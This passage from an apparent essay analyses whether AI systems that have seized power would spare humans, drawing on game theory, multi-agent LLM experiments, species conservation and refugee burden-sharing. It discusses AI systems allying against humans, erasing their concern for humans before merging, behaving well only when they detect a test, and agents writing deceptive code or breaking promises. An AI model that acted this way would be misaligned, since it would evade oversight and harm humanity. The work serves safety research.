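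The same logic is discouraging for the thousand AI systems if each can adjust its contribution. Deciding separately, they give about 1,000 units in total. Systems that signed an agreement to maximise their joint values would give 1,000 units each, and non-members would give nothing. Raising the total from 1,000 to 3,000 is worth about 1,100 units to each system, more than the 1,000 it would give, so three systems would rather sign than have no agreement. If one of them left, the other two would abandon the agreement, because doubling the total is worth only about 690 units to each. But a fourth system would not sign, since raising the total from 3,000 to 4,000 is worth only about 290 units to it. The agreement would therefore have three members and provide 3% of what humans need.

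A refuge that is useless until complete would get more support. It takes 100,000 units and no system would give more than 1,000, so an agreement needs about a hundred members, each of which knows that the refuge depends on its contribution. Humans live if about a hundred systems accept that they will be the ones to contribute while the other 900 free ride.

Some treaties achieve much more cooperation than the simple model predicts. Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett thinks the benefits were so large that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. It was harder to win over poorer countries and keep production from moving to non-members, which required payments and trade sanctions. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) argue in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global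 Public Goods* that linking a public good to trade can at best turn the free-rider problem into a coordination game, in which each party wants to cooperate if enough others do.

AI systems that care only slightly about humans would be poor at enforcing an agreement to protect them. A system that would give up only a billionth of its resources for humans would not refuse valuable trade to punish a free rider. But AI systems may want a general agreement anyway, to avoid wars with one another. If protection for humans were a minor clause in that agreement, a system could escape the clause only by giving up peace as well, and it would hardly do that to save a ten-billionth of its resources.

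Such a clause could require little from each member. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) found in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* that coalitions can be large when members cooperate only partly. An agreement in which many systems each give a little could keep humans alive, because humans need only a tenth of what the thousand systems would give if they cooperated fully.

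### Charging for consent

When an agreement needs every system's consent, those that care least about humans can demand resources from the others in return for agreeing. Suppose a thousand equal systems must all slow their industry for a month to keep Earth livable, and one of them is indifferent to humans. That system would lose about one part in 60 billion of its resources from the delay, which the other 999 could easily replace. But each of the others would give as much as a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive, so the indifferent system could demand nearly 60,000 times what it would lose.

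If a system can gain this much by holding out, systems that do care have a reason to pretend they don't. And if two systems each demand nearly everything the others would give, the deal fails, even though all thousand systems could have gained from it.

Merging has a similar weakness. In the merged agent, each of the thousand systems in effect contributes 1,000 of the million units that go to humans. If one system erases its concern for humans before the merger, the merged agent spends 1,000 more units on that system's own projects and 0.1% less on humans. By its original values, the system would count the reduction in spending on humans as a loss of about 1 unit. So each system gains by erasing its concern, and if all of them do, humans get nothing. Inspecting the systems' minds at the moment of merging wouldn't prevent this, because the concern would really be gone. The systems would need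 records of what each of them used to value, or an agreement on the weights made before any of them had time to change.

### How much a system can see

All the hopeful cases depend on AI systems being able to verify what others will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information can be useless. If each system can change what its program does without changing what the other system sees, the outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, where neither system contributes. Behavioural tests have this flaw when a system can tell that it is being tested, because it can then behave well only during tests.

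Their simulations also showed an abrupt threshold. Programs that cooperated only when the probability of facing a suitable partner was at least 80% never reached full cooperation when their information removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program they faced, but always did at 48%. Programs that required a higher probability needed more information, and those that required certainty had to identify the other program exactly. These figures come from one small set of programs, and the researchers acknowledge a large gap between such simple programs and neural networks.

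Language models are already fairly good at reading simple programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated game and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance. In another experiment, agents told to deceive sometimes wrote programs meant mainly to mislead the other player.

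Newer models would presumably score higher, but these were short scripts written by people. An AI system's aims are encoded in billions of numbers set by training, and nobody designed those numbers to be inspected. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the supplement to their book, that AI systems could redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. Superintelligent systems might well manage this, but it would help humans only if it happened before the systems had finished competing for Earth. A system in a close race may not stop to redesign itself.

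### Agreements that leave humans out

Yudkowsky and Soares describe these abilities as a danger. They also reject the hope that AI systems will need property rights and a rule of law that could also protect humans. They argue that two AI systems can promise to respect each other's property without recognising anyone else's, just as you wouldn't see a farmer take eggs from a hen and conclude that he was a thief who might rob you too. Humans also couldn't tell an honest design for a jointly built AI from one that would cheat them, so they would have nothing to contribute to such a deal.

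*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches the same conclusion without assuming that AI systems can read each other's minds. It too compares AI systems to colonial powers, and it describes a tribe trying to play two of them off against each other. The powers talk far more often and more easily with each other than with the tribe, and each can offer the other more than the tribe can, so they divide the tribe's land. A commenter replied that AI systems with some concern for humans might form their own coalition, since humanity's welfare gives them an obvious aim to unite around, as democracy did for the Allies in the Second World War.

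Humans could benefit from an agreement among AI systems without being parties to it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people have made laws to protect pets and ecosystems because people value them. But an agreement can only reflect what its members care about. If a thousand systems all give humans zero weight, an agent formed by merging them will too, and it may use up the Earth's resources more efficiently than a thousand competing systems would.

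AI systems that reward one another for cooperating may still not protect the harmless. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a tournament between nine plain-English strategies for a game in which one player decides whether to share a sum with another or keep it all. The decider can read the other player's strategy, and a language model works out what the decider's own strategy implies. When Glass simulated strong competition, the strategies that shared only under certain conditions did best. About 80% of starting mixtures led to a population in which players who always shared died out, partly because one successful strategy took from anyone who shared with selfish players. In the other 20%, the players who always shared survived because of a strategy called Chivalry, which treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares.

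An AI system that cares about humans could follow a rule like Chivalry by cooperating only with systems that spare humans. In the example with A, B and C, B owns 1% of all resources, and keeping humans alive takes one part in 10 billion. B could refuse to join any general agreement that didn't protect humans. The other systems might be able to defeat B and take its resources, but keeping humans alive would take only a hundred-millionth as much as B owns. They would probably accept B's condition, unless one of them wanted humans dead or wanted Earth itself.

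## How do groups of present-day AI agents handle shared responsibilities?

In most of the examples so far, AI systems fail humans because each decides not to help, either because it expects another to do so or because its own contribution won't change the outcome. A group can also fail because no member treats a task as its own, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. This could happen even if keeping humans alive took almost no effort or resources, because a system that never checks whether anyone is looking after humans won't weigh whether to help. Researchers have begun to look for this problem in groups of language-model agents, which are language models that can run programs, edit files and send messages.

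### Whose job is safety?

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent, and separately a team of one manager and eight programmers, to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant spending at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many sepsis cases to miss to save money.

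The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles when the most popular ones were mostly misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

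To find out what went wrong, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. These are correlations, since the researchers did not control which teams ran tests. Programmers in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work, even when they saw harm that they would have dealt with if working alone. Developers often want agents to keep to their assignments, but here it meant that no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

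The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team. The table shows each one's average improvement over the ordinary team across the five models, in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
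| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. On the sepsis task, naming a lead alone made up for the effect of working in a team, but on the news task it did almost nothing without the document. The document seems to have worked differently, by making agents more cautious rather than more likely to test or fix the program. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

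One of the unsuccessful arrangements is especially relevant to AI systems that all care a little. The researchers told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any problem it saw, whoever had caused it. On the sepsis task this did not close the gap, although giving the same duty to one programmer usually did. But a manager had appointed that programmer as lead, and its teammates let it change their work. Independent AI systems would have no such manager or permission unless they had agreed on them beforehand.

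### When each agent serves a different person

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied groups in which each agent worked for a different user, and compared them with a single coordinator agent that served every user. In one of the paper's four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs, so somebody had to decide which jobs mattered most. With Claude Opus 5, groups whose agents could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while coordinators achieved 64%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

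Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The number of active agents changed much less, from about 2.6 to 1.6 with Sonnet 5 and from 3.3 to 4 with GPT-5.6-sol. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, where each member of a larger group is less likely to help but somebody often still does. One or two active agents were too few to manage sixteen people's work, though they might be enough to build a refuge.

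Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results at every team size. With 4 or 8 users, teams whose lead had instructions to rank jobs by value did even better than the coordinator. In another setting, where agents had to get software changes approved before a deadline, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they all knew the order of priority.

In a third setting, agents placed group orders and bookings, and often confirmed them before reading a message that contained another user's request. Putting one agent in charge of confirming did not help. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases with this change, the group honoured the request 47% of the time, compared with 45% when they reran them unchanged. When the software blocked confirmation until the agent had read its messages, the figure was 73%.

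The fourth setting was a fully booked clinic, where agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. For 57% of the patients these teams missed, the agent handling the case had all the facts showing it was urgent but still did not book them in time. A set of instructions that included a rule against passing urgent patients on to any alternative raised the teams' success across all cases from 70.5% to 95.3%. The agents were able to do the job, and failed mainly because they did not treat it as something they had to finish.

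A coordinator also receives every user's request directly, which is an advantage unrelated to responsibility. Comparing teams with coordinators therefore overstates how much harm diffusion of responsibility does on its own. The tests in which a lead joined an existing team are better evidence.

### Fair shares and free riding

Games with simple payoffs make it easier to separate neglect from free riding. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six agents play a threshold public goods game. Each agent started with 40 units and, in each of ten rounds, could add 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool held less than 120 units at the end, all the agents lost their remaining savings with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 100%. A fair share was 20 units per agent.

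Four of the five models gave about a fair share at every risk level from 10% to 100%. The table shows results for three situations where giving could not raise an agent's own payoff. In the last column, the other five players were scripts that always gave the maximum, which was enough to reach the target without the model.

| Model | Units given at zero risk | Units given at zero risk when told that only its own payoff matters | Units given beside five generous partners |
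|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 32.9 |

Most of these models behaved more like donors who always give a fixed share than like the free riders the theory predicts. But three of the four models that gave at zero risk stopped most of their giving when the instructions stated a selfish goal. AI systems that had seized power would have goals of their own, so we can infer little about what they would do from models that give a fair share when the instructions mention no goal.

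GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to free riding. It gave only 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents, which gave far more than their share. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the contribution threshold, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Qwen agent typically gave 2 units per round and then nothing in the last round, which left the pool just short. Groups whose other members gave more than necessary could make up the shortfall.

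The volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, is closer to the case of a refuge. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of small open models play it for 200 rounds, at several stages of the models' training. When a volunteer had to give up an eighth of what each player gained, models that had only learned to predict text volunteered 81% of the time, compared with 46% after the further training that turns such models into assistants. If three agents decided independently at these rates, the share of rounds with no volunteer would be less than 1% before the extra training and about 16% after it.

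The cost of volunteering had surprisingly little effect on the trained models. When it was seven eighths of the benefit, they still volunteered 34% of the time. For a single round with three identical players, the theory predicts that volunteering falls from 65% to 6% as the cost rises to that level. Averaged over six games, showing the trained models the last 40 rounds instead of the last two reduced cooperation by 11 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the untrained versions. This is a bad sign for any arrangement that has to last, although the largest of these models had only 8 billion parameters.

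Agents also sometimes fail to help when they would lose little by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents needed information that other agents held, and those agents lost nothing by sending it. All the agents had instructions to maximise the group's success, but some of the eight models still withheld information.

### Do reasoning, punishment and talk help?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* tested whether agents that reason more carefully cooperate better. Seven agents each received 20 tokens per round and could join a group whose members rewarded or punished one another. Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, gave 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in a similar experiment. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4. But o3-mini gave more when set to reason for longer, with 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting and 12.6 at the highest, though the 12.6 comes from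 a single run. These models are now old, and the results don't show that reasoning in general makes agents selfish.

All the models also preferred to enforce cooperation with rewards, while people punished more often than they rewarded. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), small models contributed slightly less when they could punish, whereas in the human experiment the option to punish had raised contributions by about twelve tokens in the last round. Models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters tended to punish those who gave more. Stronger punishment spread cooperation in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), but the researchers had assigned the agents their strategies, so the result mostly shows that models follow instructions.

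Communication works best when the agents already want the same outcome. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested groups of four different models in a stag hunt, a game in which an agent gains from cooperating only if others cooperate too. Letting each agent send one word beforehand raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. In a public goods game with punishment, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell by almost a third because agents that announced they would cooperate became targets. When the researchers raised the return on contributions so that each agent got back every token it put in, agents that could talk gave everything, but they no longer had a reason to free ride.

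Promises are less useful when agents gain by breaking them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that nine models' rate of breaking public promises in a volunteer's dilemma stayed between 35% and 41%, with no trend as groups grew from 3 to 10 agents. Messaging can also make teams less successful. In the clinic experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, Opus 5 teams that shared only patient notes and a calendar succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams that could also message one another.

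### A lake that cannot feed everyone

In the 2024 GovSim study, groups of agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a few models kept the resource going, and most failures came from not thinking through the long-term consequences. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models in a similar fishery and let the agents write laws as short programs and vote on them. Five agents each needed 7 fish per round, and the remaining stock doubled after every round, up to the lake's capacity.

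When the lake could supply 50 fish per round and the agents needed only 35, groups without laws got through all twelve rounds with nobody starving in 52.5% of runs. Groups with laws did so in 75% of runs, but the difference was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. Groups of newer models therefore still often fail even when there are enough fish. When the lake could supply only 28 fish per round, the success rate was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

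Letting one agent make laws without a vote raised success under this scarcity only to 15%, which was not a significant improvement. This agent had power but no particular duty to keep the others alive, whereas the safety lead in the sepsis experiment had both. With a reserve of 100 units, 27.5% of groups succeeded, nearly all by sharing the reserve and keeping all five members. This result fits the argument that agents will look after others when it takes little from them, but every agent in this game could vote and catch fish, while humans would be more like a sixth party that could do neither.

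The agents' willingness to sacrifice someone depended heavily on the wording. Adding one sentence could raise the rate at which agents voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Even with the wording held fixed, their votes depended on whether they could see a victim. In Rehm's repeated votes on a law that removed a member, the law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. Showing the voters the law's full code did not eliminate the difference. Deaths from industrial heat would likewise come later and have no named victim.

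## What does the conservation of other species show?

Christiano's argument for slight kindness started from how people treat cows. Soares preferred the example of horses, whose numbers collapsed when cars replaced them. He wrote in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the remaining horses are around because some people care about them.

Wildlife conservation resembles the AI scenario more closely than either, because nearly 200 governments and millions of private donors control almost everything on Earth, and many of them care slightly about creatures that have no power.

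### How much people spend on nature

*An overview of global biodiversity finance* (OECD, 2026) estimates that total spending on biodiversity was between $75 billion and $92 billion a year from 2023 to 2025, according to the OECD's announcement, carried by Eco News (2026). That is about 0.07–0.08% of world output, which is at least 600 times the millionth that Christiano thought humanity would easily exceed, and over 600,000 times a billionth. The true share is probably a little higher, because the figures for governments' domestic spending cover only 104 countries with 61% of world output (Lytvynova, 2026, in Ukrainian).

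Much of this money buys things people want for themselves, such as clean water and national parks. Governments spend around two thirds of it in their own countries. Aid for nature abroad is a better sign of unselfish concern. It averaged $16.1 billion a year, still about 140 millionths of world output.

Even so, wildlife populations have declined by 73% since 1970, according to Altiorem's summary of *State of finance for nature 2026*. This figure is an average over monitored vertebrate populations, so it doesn't mean that 73% of all wild animals have gone. IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated in 2019 that about a million species were at risk of extinction, and that people had wiped out at least 680 vertebrate species since the 16th century.

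### Why slight concern fails species

Species keep disappearing because saving them takes far more than a millionth of what people have. In the Kunming-Montreal framework of 2022, nearly every country agreed to close a funding gap of $700 billion a year, about 0.6% of world output. They planned to raise biodiversity spending to at least $200 billion a year by 2030 and cut harmful subsidies by at least $500 billion.

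By the UN Environment Programme's wider measure of spending on nature, the world spent $220 billion in 2023 and needs to spend $571 billion a year by 2030, according to the ELD Initiative, a partner in the programme's research. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a margin of about 0.4, well below the level at which slight concern is enough. The margin would be higher if people would spend more when deciding together. By contrast, AI systems might lose one part in 60 billion of their long-run resources by waiting a month to spare humanity. If they gave up the share that people now spend on biodiversity, their margin would be about 40 million.

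Conservation is expensive because wild animals live on land and in water that people can use for something else. Anyone who wants to keep a forest has to outbid ranchers, loggers and builders, whom governments often subsidize. UNEP's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* estimates that spending and investment that harmed nature came to $7.3 trillion in 2023, 33 times what went into helping it. Governments contributed $2.4 trillion of this through subsidies for things like fossil fuels, farming and construction. They pay these subsidies because they want cheap food and energy more than they want wildlife, not because they want to kill animals.

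AI systems would be in a similar position to humans as long as they had only Earth to use, because sparing the land humans live on would take a noticeable share of their resources. Conservation is therefore discouraging evidence about the first years after a takeover, but much weaker evidence about a later period in which the systems control other stars.

### When a few rescuers are enough

Captive breeding is close to a best-shot good, since one healthy herd can keep a species alive. Père David's deer is the clearest example. By about 1900, floods and hungry soldiers had nearly wiped out the last herd in China, which lived in an imperial hunting park near Beijing. European zoos owned a few deer each, too scattered to sustain the species. The 11th Duke of Bedford gathered 18 of them at Woburn Abbey, his English estate, and all Père David's deer alive today descend from that herd. The species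 returned to China in 1985, and thousands now live there.

The Arabian oryx needed several rescuers. In 1962 the Fauna Preservation Society, a British charity, captured three of the last wild ones. London Zoo and the rulers of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia gave six more, and the nine became a breeding herd at Phoenix Zoo in Arizona. Hunters had killed the last wild oryx by 1972, but conservationists released captive-bred animals in Oman in 1982.

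The California condor was down to 27 birds in 1987, when biologists took the last wild one into captivity. The US and Californian governments, two zoos and several charities have together spent a few million dollars a year on saving the species, less than one ten-millionth of world output. More than 500 condors are now alive, over half of them in the wild.

Once the animals leave captivity, they depend on the restraint of many people. In 1996 poachers in Oman began catching oryx to sell to private collectors, and by 2007 they had reduced a wild population of about 450 to 65. That year the government cut the oryx sanctuary by 90% to look for oil, and UNESCO removed the site from the World Heritage List, which it had never done to any site before. Condors, which feed on carcasses, still die from swallowing fragments of hunters' lead bullets. California has banned lead ammunition for hunting,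 but a few hunters who ignore the ban can kill birds that took years to breed.

The vaquita, a small porpoise in Mexico's Gulf of California, has no safe refuge, and only about ten are left. They drown in fishing nets, and a handful of illegal nets could kill the rest even if every other fisherman obeyed the law. In 2017 an international team tried to move some vaquitas into protected pens, but gave up after the first one they caught became so stressed that they released it and the second died. With a refuge, one party can protect a species without relying on the restraint of all the others, but only if the species can live there. Humans would cope better than vaquitas, though nobody has yet kept people alive for generations in a sealed habitat.

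Progress on the Kunming-Montreal framework fits this contrast between rescue and restraint. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026) reports that the UN's first review found fewer than half of the assessed national targets on track. Targets on business, consumption and harmful subsidies, which need changes well beyond environment ministries, were among those furthest behind. The UN's biodiversity conference in Yerevan in October 2026 brought $500 million in new money through a Species Recovery Alliance, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity. The comparison is rough, because reforming whole industries is harder than funding rescues for many reasons besides the number of parties involved.

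### Do donor countries free ride?

Under the framework, rich countries were to provide developing countries with at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that they missed this target. The OECD's average of $16.1 billion suggests a shortfall of around a fifth, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same funding.

The target is collective, with no agreed share for each country, so a donor can give little without breaking a specific promise. The most heated argument at Yerevan was about who should pay. Some countries with large economies wanted to add others to the list of expected donors. The conference agreed that countries wishing to join could "signal interest" in confidential talks before the next conference, in 2028, so a country that would rather leave the cost to others can stay silent.

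The Cali Fund relies even more on goodwill. Countries created it so that companies using genetic data from wild species could help pay for conservation. Payment is voluntary, and the fund had raised only $6,000 by October 2026, according to The Straits Times (2026). A company that pays nothing can still use public genetic data and shares in any benefit to nature.

These cases could reflect either free riding or indifference, since both would produce the same results. A company that places no value on wildlife wouldn't protect it even if no other company would. Free riders would also cut back when others gave more, but the OECD's totals don't show that. International public funding rose by 94% between 2018–20 and 2023–24, while domestic public spending rose by 16% in the 63 countries with consistent data. Private investment grew by 73% between 2018–20 and 2023–25. But concern may have grown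 everywhere, and totals can hide cuts by individual donors.

The increase may not last. Delegates at Yerevan pointed to falling aid and a 27% drop in environmental funding for 2026–30. Support for protected and conserved areas had already fallen from over $1.2 billion in 2023 to $1 billion in 2025, according to Eco-Business.

### Favourite animals

Donors also concentrate on some species and ignore others. Guénard and colleagues (2025) examined about 14,600 conservation projects spanning 25 years and found that over four fifths of the money went to vertebrates and that only about 6% of threatened species received any support.

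Chung's model offers one explanation. In it, supporters of a cause such as animal rights free ride on one another, but not on donors who favour other causes. How much each donor gives therefore depends on the number of donors per cause. If a society gains donors much faster than causes, the share of income that each donor gives falls towards zero, but if causes multiply along with donors, everyone can keep giving at least some fixed share. The result is theoretical, and Chung doesn't test it on conservation data.

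Chung also asks whether a charity should raise money for each cause separately or for all of them together. In a version with ten species, two donors have different favourites. If a species has received x units in total, another unit for it is worth 3/(1 + 4x) to the donor whose favourite it is and 1/(1 + 4x) to the other. Keeping a unit is worth 1. With separate appeals, each donor gives its favourite 0.5 units, the point at which 3/(1 + 4x) falls to 1, and the other eight species get nothing.

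Suppose the charity runs a single appeal and will spend all the money on whichever species turns out to need it, with each of the ten equally likely. A donor's first unit is then worth (3 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.2 on average. Donors stop giving when the total, X, brings 1.2/(1 + 4X) down to 1, which happens at only 0.05 units. The joint fund could help any of the ten species, but it raises a twentieth as much. Even a charity that cared about all ten equally would do better with separate appeals, because it would have a 20% chance of holding 0.5 units for the species in need, or 0.1 on average, compared with 0.05 from the joint fund.

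Neglected species may stay neglected even when donors would like them to survive. Humans would be in a similar position if AI systems divided their concern among many causes. Humans would be safer if they were one rich system's favourite cause than if every system mildly supported them along with a thousand others.

Donors can also discourage one another from giving. In Chung's example of a polarised society, each side regards the other's causes as harmful, which leads both to give less to their own. Similarly, a system that wanted to preserve humans might put less into doing so if others spent heavily on things that made human survival seem less worthwhile.

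### Where animals are a poor guide

People have selfish reasons to protect nature, because nearly half of the world economy depends significantly on it, according to Capacity4dev's *State of finance for nature 2026*. AI systems that had taken over might need nothing from humans. Conservation spending is therefore higher than we should expect from the powerful when they act from concern alone. Many species have gone extinct despite those selfish reasons, which makes the record of extinctions a worse sign for humans under AI.

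People also act slowly. The countries in the biodiversity convention hold their main conference every two years. If AI industry doubled every ten days, as in the earlier example of a race, it would double about 73 times between conferences. AI systems could also negotiate much faster, and there might be only a few of them rather than almost 200 governments and billions of people. But a system that cared about humans might have only days to protect them, while the Duke of Bedford had years to collect his deer.

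Another difference is that conservationists usually try to save species, while humans want to survive as individuals. The Arabian oryx is considered a conservation success even though hunters killed every one left in the wild. Conservationists will also kill animals of one species to protect another. In the Galápagos Islands, they shot well over 100,000 goats that were eating the vegetation giant tortoises and other native animals needed. An AI system with the same attitude could keep a few thousand people in a reserve and consider humanity saved.

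Horses survived as a species too, with plenty of people to look after them. But their numbers fell by more than 80% from the peak around 1910, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, another page of their book's supplement. If a population of 8 billion humans fell by the same proportion, fewer than 1.6 billion would remain.

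## What does the sharing of refugee protection among states show?

Unlike most conservationists, governments that protect refugees are trying to keep particular individuals safe, which is closer to what humans would want from AI systems. Refugees have fled war or persecution in their own country and depend on states that mostly profess some concern for them. Nearly 150 states have joined the 1951 Refugee Convention or its later protocol, and many help fund UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency. But no binding rule sets what a state must do for refugees in other countries, so each state can leave their protection to other states.

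### Why states leave refugees to one another

In *Burden-sharing during refugee emergencies* (1998), the political scientist Astri Suhrke asked why countries had some success in sharing the burdens of defence and environmental protection, but much less in sharing refugees. She argued that refugee protection is a global public good. When one country admits refugees, it relieves suffering that other countries care about and makes disorder less likely to spread, so the others have a reason to free ride. Suhrke thought states had overcome this only when a dominant country such as the United States took on most of the burden for its own reasons, much like the leading member of Olson's privileged group.

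Two years earlier, in *Responsibility Sharing*, Suhrke and Asha Hans had listed special ties that lead states to admit refugees, such as shared ethnicity, foreign policy or a need for labour. They thought legal duty and humanitarian concern were rarely enough alone, unless the number of refugees was quite small. They also noted how easily most states had insulated themselves from the wars in the former Yugoslavia and the genocide in Rwanda. A distant state that can insulate itself gains little security from protecting refugees. Its remaining motive is humanitarian concern, the one most like an AI system's residual concern for humans.

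### What the helpers gain

Alexander Betts, who studies the politics of refugees, replied in 2003 that protecting refugees also brings benefits that only the protecting state enjoys, such as prestige and national security. A state can't get these by free riding, so it has a reason to help even when others already are. *Refugee Protection as a Public Good* (2024) reviews later research that mostly supports this. For example, states that had received more Syrian refugees gave more money to Syrians in camps near Syria, which suggests that they expected to benefit. According to the review, Betts later argued that the benefits are mainly regional, because a refugee crisis affects neighbouring countries most.

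Thielemann and Dewan (2007), in *Why States Don't Defect*, discuss another possibility, that countries specialise in what they do best. A country that admits few refugees may look like a free rider even if it sends many peacekeepers.

Betts (2008), in *International Cooperation in the Global Refugee Regime*, studied four attempts by UNHCR between 1980 and 2005 to get rich countries to help refugees in poorer regions. Two succeeded and two failed. He considered altruism as an explanation for the successes but rejected it, concluding that rich countries had contributed only when they saw a link to their own interests in migration, security or trade.

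Betts also argued that the usual free-rider model treats states as more alike than they are. Refugees arrive in a neighbouring country whether it wants them or not, while a rich country far away can choose whether to get involved. He modelled this as a "suasion game". In the table, the first number is the neighbour's ranking of the outcome and the second is the distant country's, with 4 the best and 1 the worst.

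| | Distant country helps | Distant country doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour cooperates | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Neighbour refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The neighbour does better by cooperating, whatever the distant country does. The distant country knows this, so it does best by not helping. The neighbour can either accept whatever help is offered or refuse to cooperate and end up worse off.

Suhrke and Betts explain the same shortage of help differently, and the difference matters for humans under AI. If states care about refugees but are free riding, an enforceable agreement could fix the problem. If rich states help only when it serves their other interests, there may be little concern for refugees on which to build an agreement. AI systems that had taken over might have no reason beyond slight care to keep humans alive, except perhaps the hope of a reward from outsiders, which Greenblatt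 includes in his estimates.

### Two cases where sharing worked

After Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in November 1956, about 200,000 people fled, most of them to Austria. Austria kept its border open and immediately asked for help. Thirty-seven countries took in about 180,000 of them. The United States and Canada each accepted nearly 40,000. Western governments had good reasons to act. They had not come to Hungary's aid, people fleeing communism were useful to them in the Cold War, and they wanted neutral Austria to remain stable. Many of the refugees were also young and skilled, and arrived when Western economies needed workers.

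The second case began with the communist victories in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia in 1975. By 1979 hundreds of thousands of refugees were in camps in South-East Asia, and boats kept arriving. That June the five members of ASEAN, the region's association of states, announced that they would accept no more. Malaysia and others were already pushing boats back to sea. In July, governments at a conference in Geneva raised the number of resettlement places they offered from 125,000 to 260,000. By the mid-1990s, countries outside the region had taken in about 1.3 million people from Indochina. The United States led the effort and took more than 800,000, partly because it felt responsible for people who had been on its side in the Vietnam War.

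ASEAN's members escaped the suasion game by threatening to refuse refugees altogether. The threat was credible because they seemed to care less about the refugees than the United States did. An AI system that cared about humans most, like B in the earlier example, could not credibly make such a threat. A less caring system that controlled the land where humans lived could get much more from the others, but this would put humans in danger.

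American interest eventually faded. When arrivals rose again in the late 1980s, governments agreed on a new plan to screen people for refugee status and send home those who failed. More than 100,000 Vietnamese went back.

### Passing the duty to a neighbour

The 1979 agreement moved refugees out of South-East Asia. Suhrke and Hans describe ASEAN's part as shifting the burden rather than sharing it. They compare states that push refugees on to "the next state" with countries that use tariffs to protect their industries at their neighbours' expense.

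Shifting can be worse than free riding, because it uses up resources. Suppose 100 refugees are heading for each of two neighbouring countries, and hosting each refugee costs 1 unit. A country can spend 20 units on a fence that diverts half of its arrivals to the other country. If only one country builds a fence, it pays 70 units in total and its neighbour pays 150. The neighbour can reduce its bill to 120 by building one too. Both countries then host 100 refugees, as they would have done without fences, and each has wasted 20 units. In reality, some refugees might also get into neither country.

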